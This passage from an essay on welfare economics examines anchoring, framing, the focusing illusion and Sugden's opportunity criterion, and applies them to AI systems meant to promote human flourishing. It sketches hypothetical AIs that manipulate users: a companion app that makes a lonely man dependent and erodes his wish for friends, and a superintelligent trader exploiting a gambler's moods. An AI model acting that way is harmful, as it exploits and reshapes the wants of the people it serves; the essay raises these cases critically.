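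A superintelligent modeler could supply some of what Khader's definition requires by predicting whether a woman would change her mind in better conditions. That prediction would also give her preferences some weight, because a preference that persisted in those conditions would not count as adaptive. But the modeler would first need an idea of basic flourishing, and Khader admits that people who don't want to flourish, even after discussion, are the difficult cases for her theory.

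### California and the focusing illusion

Both the experience view and the list view need judgments about how much different parts of life matter, and people seem to construct some of those judgments on the spot. Schkade and Kahneman, in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California in the 1990s. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life overall and with 11 aspects of it, from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student with their own values and interests at one of the other universities. After adjusting for differences such as sex and ethnicity, the gaps between the regions looked like this:

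| California minus Midwest | Residents' own ratings | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Financial situation | 0.08 | −0.32 | 0.26 |

Californians liked their winters far more than Midwesterners did, as predicted, but they were no more satisfied with their lives. Students had expected Californians to be more satisfied, a mistake that Schkade and Kahneman call a focusing illusion. People who imagine living in another region think about how it differs from home, while people who live there mostly think about other things. Students also rated climate as more important for a person in the other region than for a person in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a 5-point scale).

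A post on Econlib (2010) offers a simpler explanation of why Californians are no more satisfied. Pleasant places attract people until high housing costs cancel out the good weather. This may be true of people who buy houses, but it doesn't fit these students well, because the Californians were no less satisfied with their finances. It also doesn't explain why climate seemed more important when students thought about somewhere else.

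A modeler that forecast satisfaction accurately would not share the students' illusion about California. But attention also affects how people judge their own lives, which is a harder problem. In another study that Schkade and Kahneman describe, researchers asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second. The modeler could predict both correlations, but it would need some other basis for deciding which order revealed how much dating matters to a student's happiness.

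### Tom Sawyer's fence

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer treats whitewashing a fence as a rare privilege, and his friends pay him for a turn. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tried something similar with poetry. They told 146 students at Berkeley that their professor, Dan Ariely, would read aloud from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. They asked half whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to listen, and the other half whether they would listen in return for $2. Then they announced that the reading was free. Of the students who had considered paying, 35% wanted to know when and where it was, compared with 8% of those who had considered taking payment.

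The students may have taken the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading. To rule this out, Ariely read a minute of Whitman to 81 students at MIT and gave them a sheet with both questions on it. The last digit of each student's social security number determined which question to answer, so the students could see that the choice was random. The effect was at least as large. Of those who answered the question about paying, 49% would attend for free, against 9% of those who answered the question about taking payment. In another version, students named larger sums for longer readings whether they were paying or charging, so either group's answers would have seemed sensible to someone who saw only those.

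These experiments measured what students expected and chose, but not how much anyone enjoyed the poetry. There may still be a fact about that enjoyment, and a modeler could forecast it. The case is more complicated if the opening question also affects the enjoyment, as Tom's performance did for his friends. If only experience matters, the modeler can still ask the question that leads to the most enjoyment, while preference-based views have no such way to choose between frames. But the experience-only view also gives the modeler a reason to manage how people see everything they do.

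Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, a poetry reading, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. But they suspect that marriage, emigration and careers are even harder to evaluate, because each combines many different experiences. They ask whether a vacation with good meals, quiet hours on the beach, screaming children and money worries is good on balance. Someone could find this hard to answer even if they knew exactly how each hour felt.

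### Who sets the weights

A list has the same difficulty, because its items have to be weighed against one another. Suppose that a modeler scores Nadia's three options out of 10, and that everyone accepts its forecasts:

| | Work | Family life | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research post abroad | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Moving near her parents | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Present job | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The present job comes last as long as work and family both count for something. But if w is the weight on work and f is the weight on family life, going abroad is better than moving home only when

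9w + 4f > 5w + 9f,

which means that w must be more than 1.25 times f. Nadia would set w high if she had read the novel first, and f high if she had gone to the hospice first. Her two informed selves could agree on the list and on every score, and their disagreement would simply reappear in the weights.

Philosophers or officials could set the weights for everyone, but outsiders are prone to the focusing illusion. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia guessed that bad moods outnumbered good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% bad moods and 53% good ones. An outsider who set the weight on mobility by imagining its loss would probably set it too high.

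A community could also decide by vote. Robeyns points out that this can bring adaptive preferences back, since a group that has learned to expect little may leave off its list whatever it believes it can't have. Letting each person set their own weights seems the most respectful option, but asking Nadia how much family matters to her also elicits a preference, and the weight people give to something can depend on how they are asked, as it did in the highway safety survey.

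### What better measurement could fix

A modeler could overcome some of these difficulties by measuring experience better. It could record feelings as they happen to avoid the bias of the peak-end rule. It could also correct for people who hide their unhappiness, as citizens of oppressive countries often do.

Bernheim describes a subtler problem, which is that people may adjust the scale they use. Suppose someone reports

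h = m + u − ū,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, u is the person's actual wellbeing and ū is the level they have come to expect. If their life improves and their expectations rise to match, they will go on reporting m. The equal ratings in California and the Midwest could therefore conceal a real difference. But both groups rated their winters on the same scale, about four points apart, so they were evidently not grading everything by local standards.

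Brain data might help detect a shift in the scale people use to report their happiness. If a promotion permanently changes someone's brain activity but their reported happiness drifts back to average, the scale has probably moved. This inference assumes that the same activity always means the same level of wellbeing, which Bernheim doubts. He may be too skeptical, and a superintelligent modeler would have far more evidence than today's scientists. In these cases, there is at least plausibly a fact for the modeler to find.

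Bernheim notes that mental wellbeing has many aspects, and that the brain may not combine them into a single quantity. If it doesn't, even a scanner that perfectly measured Nadia's pride, calm, loneliness and excitement could not give an overall score, because there would be no weights in her brain for it to find. He adds that people judge their lives differently at 25 and at 50, so someone has to decide which perspective counts.

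Even pain has to be weighted, and v sets the weight in the formula for total utility. A minute at a pain of 8 is as bad as two minutes at 4 if v makes the stronger pain count twice as much, and worse if v makes it count three times as much. To find v, someone must judge how long a mild pain has to last before it is as bad as a short, severe one. People may agree closely about this for two pains of the same kind, but they are much less likely to agree about how many pleasant evenings make up for a lonely decade.

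### AI that aims at flourishing

Recent proposals for AI systems that promote human flourishing face the same problem. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people live well. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count health, meaning, character and close relationships among the parts of flourishing, and accept that the right mix varies between people and cultures.

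They worry that such a system could push its users toward a narrow set of values and call this kindness. They argue that users and communities should decide what the system aims at. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes the system to help align daily actions with deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Ted could ask his assistant to talk him out of buying cigarettes, while another smoker could ask for one that simply follows instructions.

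This is a good answer for people like Ted, who know what they want to change. People like Mary may keep whichever setting is already ticked, in which case the designer of the setup screen has made much of the choice for them.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, is more concerned with wants that AI produces. An AI system can become very good at satisfying desires it helped create or intensify, so satisfied users are weak evidence that it does them good. Ruan would measure the system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what they would have had without it. A companion app that made a lonely man want only its company would score badly if he lost the ability to make friends, however much he enjoyed it. For the most important capabilities, Ruan sets thresholds below which gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss.

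Ruan offers no universal formula. People would first have to decide openly which dimensions count, where the thresholds lie, what to compare the results with and who has the right to settle these questions. That openness is welcome but hard to maintain when the system also influences the people who decide. After a year with the app, the man may sincerely say that human friends matter little to him. His loss is then large by the weights he would have given before he installed it, but almost nothing by his present weights.

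## The view that options and the way wants form should be protected instead

Whether the companion app harmed the lonely man seems to depend on which weights count, those he had before he installed it or those he has now. Some economists and AI researchers think outsiders should try to protect him without settling that question or deciding which life is better for him. They could check what he is still able to do. If he can make friends as easily as before, he has lost no options, whatever he now wants. Or they could examine how his wants changed, and object if the app deceived him or was designed to make him dependent.

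### Advice for individuals

Robert Sugden, the critic of nudging, argues for protecting people's options in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He is a contractarian, meaning that he looks for rules and institutions that each person could accept from their own point of view. He addresses individuals who are deciding what they want from markets and governments, whereas most welfare economists address an imagined planner who wants to do the most good overall. He follows the economist James Buchanan, who thought a government should supply a public good only as far as the people who benefit are willing to share the cost.

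In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares his role to a financial adviser's. A 30-year-old choosing a pension doesn't know whether she will one day want a world cruise, care for dementia, a first home for her children or a legacy for stray dogs. Her adviser can still tell her that a larger pension is better for her than a smaller one, other things being equal.

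People can value having options even when they know that arbitrary influences will affect what they choose. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty but dislikes sweetness, and after some hesitation he buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have left without one. His preference for the drink is unstable, but on reflection he is still glad that he was able to buy it.

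In a market, a person's opportunity set contains every combination of goods they could get by trading at the going prices. According to Sugden's opportunity criterion, a larger set is in each person's interest, whether or not their choices are consistent. The criterion ranks two sets only if one contains everything in the other and something more. Mary has more opportunity if her employer offers Bronze and Gold than if it offers Bronze alone, but the criterion doesn't rank Bronze and Gold against Bronze and Silver.

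The criterion also ignores what people actually choose. New evidence of inconsistency therefore can't weaken it, as it can weaken Bernheim and Rangel's ranking.

### The gambler who sells at a loss

A person who keeps changing their mind can lose money by using their options. Sugden tests his view on a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. A gambler can buy the ticket today for £11 and sell it back tomorrow for £9. When he is unhappy he likes risk and values the ticket at more than £11, but when he is happy he values it at less than £9. Each mood is equally likely on each day. If he is unhappy today and happy tomorrow, he will buy the ticket, sell it back, and lose £2.

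Sugden gives the outcomes these values:

| Outcome | Value when unhappy | Value when happy |
|---|---|---|
| Never buys | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and keeps the ticket | 2 | −2 |
| Buys and sells it back | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the gambler is unhappy today. If he is free to buy and sell, he will buy, and there is an even chance that he will sell tomorrow. The average result is worth 0.5 by his unhappy values and −1.5 by his happy ones. If someone bans resale, the figures are 2 and −2. If someone stops him buying, both are 0. Now give his unhappy values a weight of *a* and his happy values a weight of 1 − *a*:

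- Full freedom scores 2*a* − 1.5.
- A ban on resale scores 4*a* − 2.
- A ban on buying scores 0.

Full freedom beats the ban on resale only if *a* is below 1/4, and beats the ban on buying only if *a* is above 3/4. So no weighting of the two moods makes full freedom the best arrangement.

Sugden replies that this calculation relies on the wrong idea of the person. In his view, the gambler is whoever he is on each day, rather than a collection of moods, and on both days he did what he wanted. Sugden turns this into a rule by working backward from the second day. Being able to keep or sell the ticket is better than having to keep it, because in one of his moods the gambler would rather sell. Being able to buy the ticket is valuable because in one of his moods he would rather have it than not. Each ban removes an option he might want, so full freedom is best under this rule.

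The reply is coherent, but it works only because each day is judged separately. In either mood, the gambler would rather never buy than lose £2 for nothing. That ranking has no effect on the result, because he doesn't face a direct choice between those two outcomes on either day. By the same reasoning, all the trades through which Lichtenstein's student lost 149 points would be acceptable.

Competition may limit such losses. Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers. He shows that this economy satisfies the criterion in equilibrium, and suggests that money pumps are benign overall. A trader who takes £2 from the gambler gives rivals a reason to offer the gambler better prices. However, competition would do little to protect him from a superintelligent trader that predicts his moods better than any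 rival can. It could drain his savings through a long series of offers, each of which he gladly accepted.

Some people want to stop themselves from choosing badly, but Sugden's rule gives no value to the power to restrict one's own future choices. Under this rule, Ted gains nothing from a scheme that would let him bar himself from buying cigarettes. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden accepts that people sometimes want outside constraints against harmful and addictive products, and that his rule may need amending for these cases. He also admits that markets serve this wish badly, since one firm can sell Ted a lock for his cigarettes and another can sell him a way to open it. But he thinks such cases are exceptional, and that most people with inconsistent preferences don't want to restrain themselves. That seems right for someone who wavers over a cold drink, but less so for someone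 with a gambling habit.

### Too many options, and someone to arrange them

The economist Christian Schubert objected that large menus can overwhelm people. He cited an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper in which a supermarket tasting booth offered either 6 jams or 24, and shoppers who sampled from the larger range were less likely to buy. Sugden replied that later research failed to replicate this result, and that Wal-Mart and Amazon have prospered by offering enormous ranges.

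This is a good answer to the claim that people generally dislike having a lot of choice. But nobody looks through everything Amazon sells. Customers mostly see what its software puts at the top of the page, and the opportunity criterion gives little basis for judging that order. Similarly, Mary can choose either health plan no matter which is the default, so her opportunity set stays the same. An AI assistant could leave every option open and still largely determine what its user picks.

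Sugden would let people decide which kinds of arrangement they accept. Most of us would admit that we don't read the small print when we renew our insurance, so we might approve of a regulator that works out which clauses matter most and makes insurers display them clearly. Sugden contrasts this with rules that force carmakers to sell more efficient cars because buyers supposedly neglect fuel costs. He thinks a contractarian cannot defend such rules unless the buyers agree that they neglect those costs. As with the insurance regulator, a person could authorize an assistant to sort restaurants by price and distance.

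This gives people some control over whoever arranges their options, but it depends on how they are thinking when they agree. Sugden accepts that the residents of a small town might vote to protect its traditional shops and then buy their groceries at a new hypermarket. He says that neither preference has more authority, and that he is advising people as market participants because he writes as an economist. He is open about this, but he has still chosen which of two conflicting frames to address. Brennan and Kliemt argue in *Sugden's community of advantage* that without substantive assumptions he risks judging from nowhere in particular, as the imagined planner does.

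The hypermarket might also change what the residents want. The economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo raised this example because they think people value a sense of agency as well as options. Sugden replies that people can consider their sense of agency when they choose, for instance by accepting a more interesting job at lower pay. But he concedes that his book doesn't consider that new tastes could spread from the hypermarket's customers to their neighbors, who would lose some of their sense of agency without having chosen anything. *Taking psychology seriously* likewise treats his criterion as a step in the right direction that makes too little use of psychology.

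The companion app shows how much this concession matters. The app gives the man another option, so by the opportunity criterion he is better off on the day he installs it. If he later stops wanting friends, he has lost nothing by that criterion as long as he could still make some.

Schubert proposes protecting people's opportunity to learn new preferences. Sugden asks which shop you would rather have for your weekly groceries, a supermarket that sells everything you normally buy or a small shop full of exotic products you have never tried. Most people would choose the supermarket, so learning new tastes can't replace getting what one wants. But the opportunity to learn them could also be worth protecting.

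### The view from manywhere

Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev share Sugden's distrust of planners but think he neglects how people come to want things. In their terms, a planner judges from nowhere, while Sugden lets each person judge from somewhere, the context that person is in. In *The view from Manywhere* (2023), they propose that people should be able to look at a choice from several of their own contexts before making it.

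Lecouteux and Mitrouchev imagine someone who often eats at a restaurant with large, tasty desserts that make him sleepy in the afternoon. Whether he orders one depends on his mood, his colleagues and whether the chef has put the cake at the front of the buffet. He can reasonably want to enjoy his lunch without worrying about the afternoon, and later reasonably wish he had skipped dessert so that he could work. They want him to settle this conflict himself, knowing what is influencing him.

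Let M be the set of features that influence his choice, and K the set of features he knows about. M∖K then contains the influences he is unaware of. One situation is better for him than another if

M∖K ⊂ M′∖K′,

where the primes mark the other situation. Suppose that the cake's size and position both influence him, and that he has noticed only its size and the color of its plate. M∖K then contains only its position. If a waiter tells him that customers tend to take whatever is in front, M∖K becomes empty and his situation improves. He may still take the cake, and may even decide to let its position settle the matter. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev don't mind, because the criterion assesses what he knows and not what he eats.

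There is some evidence that people want this kind of help. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which participants said 85% of the time that they wanted their choices to follow a standard principle of rational choice. When participants revised choices that broke a principle, about 79% of the revisions made them follow it. These results count against Sugden's suggestion that inconsistency rarely bothers people. However, the participants endorsed the principles in the abstract, and Lichtenstein's student shows that someone can want to be consistent without knowing which answer to change.

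A superintelligent modeler could meet this criterion very well, since it could tell people exactly what was influencing them. But it would have to choose what to tell them first. The criterion can't rank a campaign that warns people about the addictive power of sugar against one that warns them about marketing, because each reveals one influence and leaves the other hidden. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest starting with whatever affects behavior most, which a modeler could measure. Yet each explanation is also a new influence, and its wording and timing may affect what the person later wants.

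The criterion is also less neutral than it looks. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev write that it is preferable for someone to smoke or overeat while understanding and accepting the reasons than to live much more healthily without knowing why. Many people would agree, but this view ranks self-knowledge above health. Another limit is that knowing how a preference formed may not help someone choose. Mary may accept a modeler's explanation that she prefers Bronze only because someone ticked it, but she still has to pick a plan.

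### Preferences as the wrong target for AI

AI researchers have also begun to ask whether a system should aim at satisfying preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize what they call the preferentist approach. On this approach, people more or less maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and an AI system serves someone by doing the same on their behalf. Developers often put the first assumption into a formula in which the probability of a choice *c* is

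P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)]),

where E[U(*c*)] is the utility that the person expects from *c*. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more and more reliably.

The formula allows only for random mistakes. It can't explain why people at the casino chose one bet and priced the other higher, because those reversals ran mostly in one direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better psychology would not be enough, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone who ranks a career above a family may never have weighed the values behind that ranking against each other, and a single utility number doesn't show this. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It is unclear what serving someone's preferences would mean once those preferences change or conflict across contexts.

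Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. People already judge doctors and accountants this way. We would blame a doctor who made a patient dependent on unnecessary appointments, even if the patient came to enjoy them. A standard for companion apps could similarly forbid an app to discourage a lonely man from seeing his friends, whatever he says about it a year later. But the people who negotiate that standard may have used such apps for years, and the apps may have shaped what they want.

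### Constructive Alignment

Other researchers ask which ways of changing someone's wants are acceptable. Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's values by how those changes come about. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for how a system behaves within its relationship with a user, whose preferences shift as the two influence each other.

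Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, have turned this concern into a set of formal conditions. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. An AI system's actions can change all four, as can the interface through which it presents information and asks questions. Kanwal and Tran want the system to promote the user's wellbeing, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

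| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences don't grow, on average |
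| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Bounded influence is the easiest condition to make exact. Write θₜ for the preferences that the person is expected to have at time *t* if they use the system, and θₜ⁰ for those expected under the baseline. With *d* for the distance between them, the condition is

Σₜ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ B, and d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ δ at every *t*,

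where B and δ are limits that someone has to set. Suppose that the lonely man's interest in human company would have stayed at 60 out of 100 without the app, and that the app lowers it by one point a week. After 9 weeks the gaps add up to 45, and after 10 weeks to 55. If B is 50, the app breaks the limit in the tenth week, however happy he is with it.

The conditions only rule out some ways of promoting a person's wellbeing. The system still has to estimate that wellbeing, which Kanwal and Tran define to include both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. Their proposal therefore needs a theory of the good. If Nadia's modeler could help her go abroad or move home without violating any of the five conditions, it would still need a way to compare the two.

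Inner coherence is also easier to satisfy than Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe someone who damages family life by working long hours to support the family, and they would restore coherence by changing the work so that it serves the family again. But the formula measures only how far the layers disagree, and the disagreement would also disappear if the person stopped caring about the family.

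### Endorsement that the influence produced

Reflective endorsement raises a more serious problem, because Kanwal and Tran assess it from the preferences the person ends up with. Like the brainwasher who leaves victims grateful, the companion app could pass this test by changing the man thoroughly enough. A less effective app might fail because it left him with some regrets.

Kanwal and Tran mention that a system could check for endorsement over time instead of at a single moment. This would catch someone who regretted the change halfway through, but not someone who approved of every small step. Their better defense is that endorsement is only one of the five conditions. If the app made the man believe his old friends disliked him, it would violate epistemic integrity. Even if the app told him no lies, the cap on influence would still apply, whatever he came to think.

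But the cap limits good influence too. Suppose an AI music teacher raised David's interest in music by one point a week, when he would otherwise have stayed indifferent. The teacher would reach the cap in the same week as the companion app. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline might be a human tutor. The music teacher could then pass, since a human tutor would also have changed David. However, someone would have to decide that a tutor's influence is normal and a flattering companion's is not. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect harm, as in addiction.

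Another reply is to get people's agreement before the influence begins. The man could tell the app on the first day to warn him if he started seeing his friends less. This is probably the best protection for someone who can foresee the danger. It is less useful to someone who has no view yet, and it gives the man's first-day self authority over a later self who may have learned something.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, try to distinguish learning from drift without relying only on the person's later approval. They suggest that a new value may improve on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it, or if it reconciles two conflicting values. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might come to see both as parts of respecting the other person, and so understand when each should come first. By this test, the lonely man seems to have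 drifted if he has simply dropped what he used to value in friendship and can't explain what was wrong with it.

The test is less helpful for Nadia. After the novel, she thinks she had neglected her own projects, and after the hospice, she thinks she had neglected other people. Each change corrects an omission, so both count as improvements, though they lead to different lives.

A deeper objection is that any list of acceptable influences reflects a view of what is good for people. Someone who belongs to a religious order may value obedience more than keeping options open, and may see constant reflection on her own motives as vain. Kanwal and Tran describe their conditions as normative choices that others could make differently, but think it better to state such choices than to hide them in a system's design. Edelman and colleagues answer that one can restrict the form of values without dictating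 their content, much as a grammar restricts sentences without determining what people say. But some of their restrictions do affect content. On one approach they discuss, acquiring wealth doesn't count as a value because it is only a means to something else, which excludes the view of a miser who values wealth for its own sake.

A more modest defense is that these conditions need less agreement than a full account of a good life. People who disagree about whether Nadia should go abroad can still agree that nobody should lie to her or cut her off from her friends. This is an advantage as long as the conditions don't conflict, but they can. Suppose the lonely man believes his friends forgot him, and the modeler knows they spent months trying to reach him. Telling him would correct a false belief, but it may change what he wants by far more than the cap on influence allows. Keeping quiet would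 respect the cap but leave him deceived about his own life. The modeler's designers would have to decide which condition takes priority, and most people would surely want it to tell him the truth.

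## How far context and upbringing make what people want

Anyone who wants to cap an AI system's influence on people's wants needs to know how easily those wants change. The five views also depend on this. If context shifts most preferences only slightly, a welfare modeler could rank most options from people's choices, and cases like Mary's and Nadia's would be rare. But if an irrelevant number can triple what people will pay for a keyboard, they may have few stable preferences for the modeler to find.

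The experiments with casino bets and coffee mugs show that preferences can depend on how researchers ask about them, but they don't show how much of what people want depends on this. Many of the best-known effects were also smaller when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

### Social security numbers and unpleasant sounds

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, who later ran the poetry reading, made the boldest claim that people make up their valuations. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), they showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could be binding, so the students had a reason to be honest.

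Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one. Ariely and his coauthors call this coherent arbitrariness, because the amounts are arbitrary but their order makes sense.

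They explain it by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. For example, the most a student would pay might be anywhere from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. If her digits are 25, her existing preferences don't settle whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she happens to say yes, she has to say yes to the better bottle too, and the most she will pay for either must now be at least $25. If she happens to say no, her later prices will probably be lower but just as orderly. In both cases, an economist who saw only those later prices could draw a normal demand curve. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a good when its price rose.

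The students may have been guessing at the keyboard's price in the shops, but unpleasant sounds have no shop price to guess at. In another experiment, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. After that, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept to hear sounds of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds, although they kept hearing the sound they were pricing.

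People might still have treated the suggested payment as a hint about how bad the sound was. To test this, Ariely and colleagues played 44 people three different sounds, each with its own suggested payment. One group saw suggestions of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw them in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so people who treated them as hints should have asked for roughly the same amount. But the first suggestion still influenced their answers. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63.

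The difficulty seems to lie partly in putting a price on things. In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, people with high social security digits asked for $5.76 on average to hear the noise, and people with low ones asked for $3.55. However, their digits had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They seemed to know roughly how unpleasant the noise was, but not how much money would make up for it. But a final experiment found similar effects when people traded one unpleasant experience against another, with no money involved.

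### What happened when others tried it

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment on consumer goods at UCLA, with a computer generating the numbers. Correlations between the number and students' selling prices ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for buying prices in the original experiment. They found even weaker effects on buying prices, and none when students priced lotteries.

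Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, went further to make sure nobody could mistake the number for information. Each of 316 students in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice, almost always with an experimenter watching, to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. The student said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest acceptable price by an estimated 2 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10 cents to a rise of 14.

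Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) found anchoring in all three of the new experiments in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. Each extra dollar in the anchor number raised offers by 19 to 26 cents on average. Numbers that students drew from a pack of cards had about as much effect as social security digits. Asking students to recall what they had paid for similar things did not noticeably weaken the effect, which is some evidence against the idea that experience protects people from anchoring.

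The table shows the ratio of the average price named by the fifth of people with the highest numbers to the average named by the fifth with the lowest. A ratio of 1 would mean the number made no difference.

| Experiment | People | Source of the number | Highest fifth ÷ lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students buying, 2003 | 55 | Social security digits | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| UCLA students selling, 2012 | 79 | Computer | 1.1 to 2.9 |
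| UCLA students buying, 2012 | 78 | Computer | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Undergraduates buying, 2019 | 116 | Social security digits or cards | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Amsterdam students selling wine, 2020 | 316 | Ten-sided die | 1.07 |

The experiment on sounds led to a sharper dispute. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated it with 116 students in Bologna. Students who got the 50-cent question asked for 29% more than those who got the 10-cent question, about half the original difference. A standardized effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here *g* was 0.26, compared with about 0.94 in the original.

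On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) called this a misdiagnosis in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*. They pointed out that the replication was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as 0.64. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to pull them down. They also found that the original paper's results lacked the statistical pattern that selective reporting tends to leave.

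The replication doesn't refute the original, and Maniadis and colleagues warned against treating one small experiment as conclusive. But the replication doesn't support the original much either. The difference between the two groups disappeared when they stopped capping answers above a dollar, and nobody can recheck the original experiment on sounds because its data are lost.

### Is the number a hint?

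Ioannidis and colleagues think the results conflict because some studies used numbers that people could have taken as informative. In the 19 studies with real payments that they collected, they found a substantial effect where this was possible and no effect where the number was plainly random. Social security digits may count as informative, since about a third of the participants in one earlier experiment said they had found theirs so. They also class the cards used by Yoon and colleagues as possibly informative, because the instructions did not rule out a link between the cards and the true price.

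That seems a fair complaint about Yoon and colleagues' third experiment, in which each product had its own deck, with numbers chosen to suit it. It is less convincing for the first, which used a single deck numbered 0 to 99 and applied the same card to all six products. Very few studies have used plainly random numbers, and most of those come from Fudenberg's team.

Yoon and colleagues argue that the effect depends instead on whether the numbers fall among prices people might actually pay. Suggested prices of $25 and $75 are both far too high for most people buying chocolates, so both may have the same effect. *Anchoring in Payment* supports this with 16 field studies of nearly 22,000 people who could pay what they wanted. In those studies, the gap between two anchors in their rank among usual payments mattered much more than the gap in money. This could explain part of the weak result at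 UCLA, but not the one in Amsterdam, where the dice gave prices both above and below the roughly €6 that students typically wanted for the wine.

Why an anchor works matters to a welfare modeler. If people take it as a hint about the market price, they hold a false belief, and a modeler could disregard the choices based on that belief, as Bernheim and Rangel would disregard the choice of a pedestrian who looks the wrong way. What the person wanted from the wine would be unchanged. If the anchor changes the valuation without changing any belief, the modeler has no mistake to correct. The experiment with three sounds is the best evidence for this more troubling possibility, but it involved only 44 people and needs a large replication with dice.

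*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). This corresponds to about 7% of the variation in people's valuations. The average correlation was 0.21 for random numbers, which Li and colleagues take to include social security digits, and 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the product. Paying people for honest answers made no clear difference.

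In a larger synthesis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes and found a much stronger average effect (*g* = 0.83), which stayed large after they allowed for extensive publication bias. However, they included all kinds of numeric judgments, such as guesses about facts, and someone who doesn't know the length of the Mississippi can sensibly take a suggested figure as a clue. They also found weaker effects, or none, when the numbers were random.

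So an irrelevant number probably changes how much people will pay in some settings, but tripling the amount seems exceptional. The claim that people have only a rough idea of what things are worth to them still holds, because even a modest effect would be hard to produce in someone with an exact figure in mind.

### Frames and nudges

In the most famous framing experiment, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of respondents chose a program that would save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Only 22% chose the first program when other respondents read the same options described by deaths, so that 400 people would die under it.

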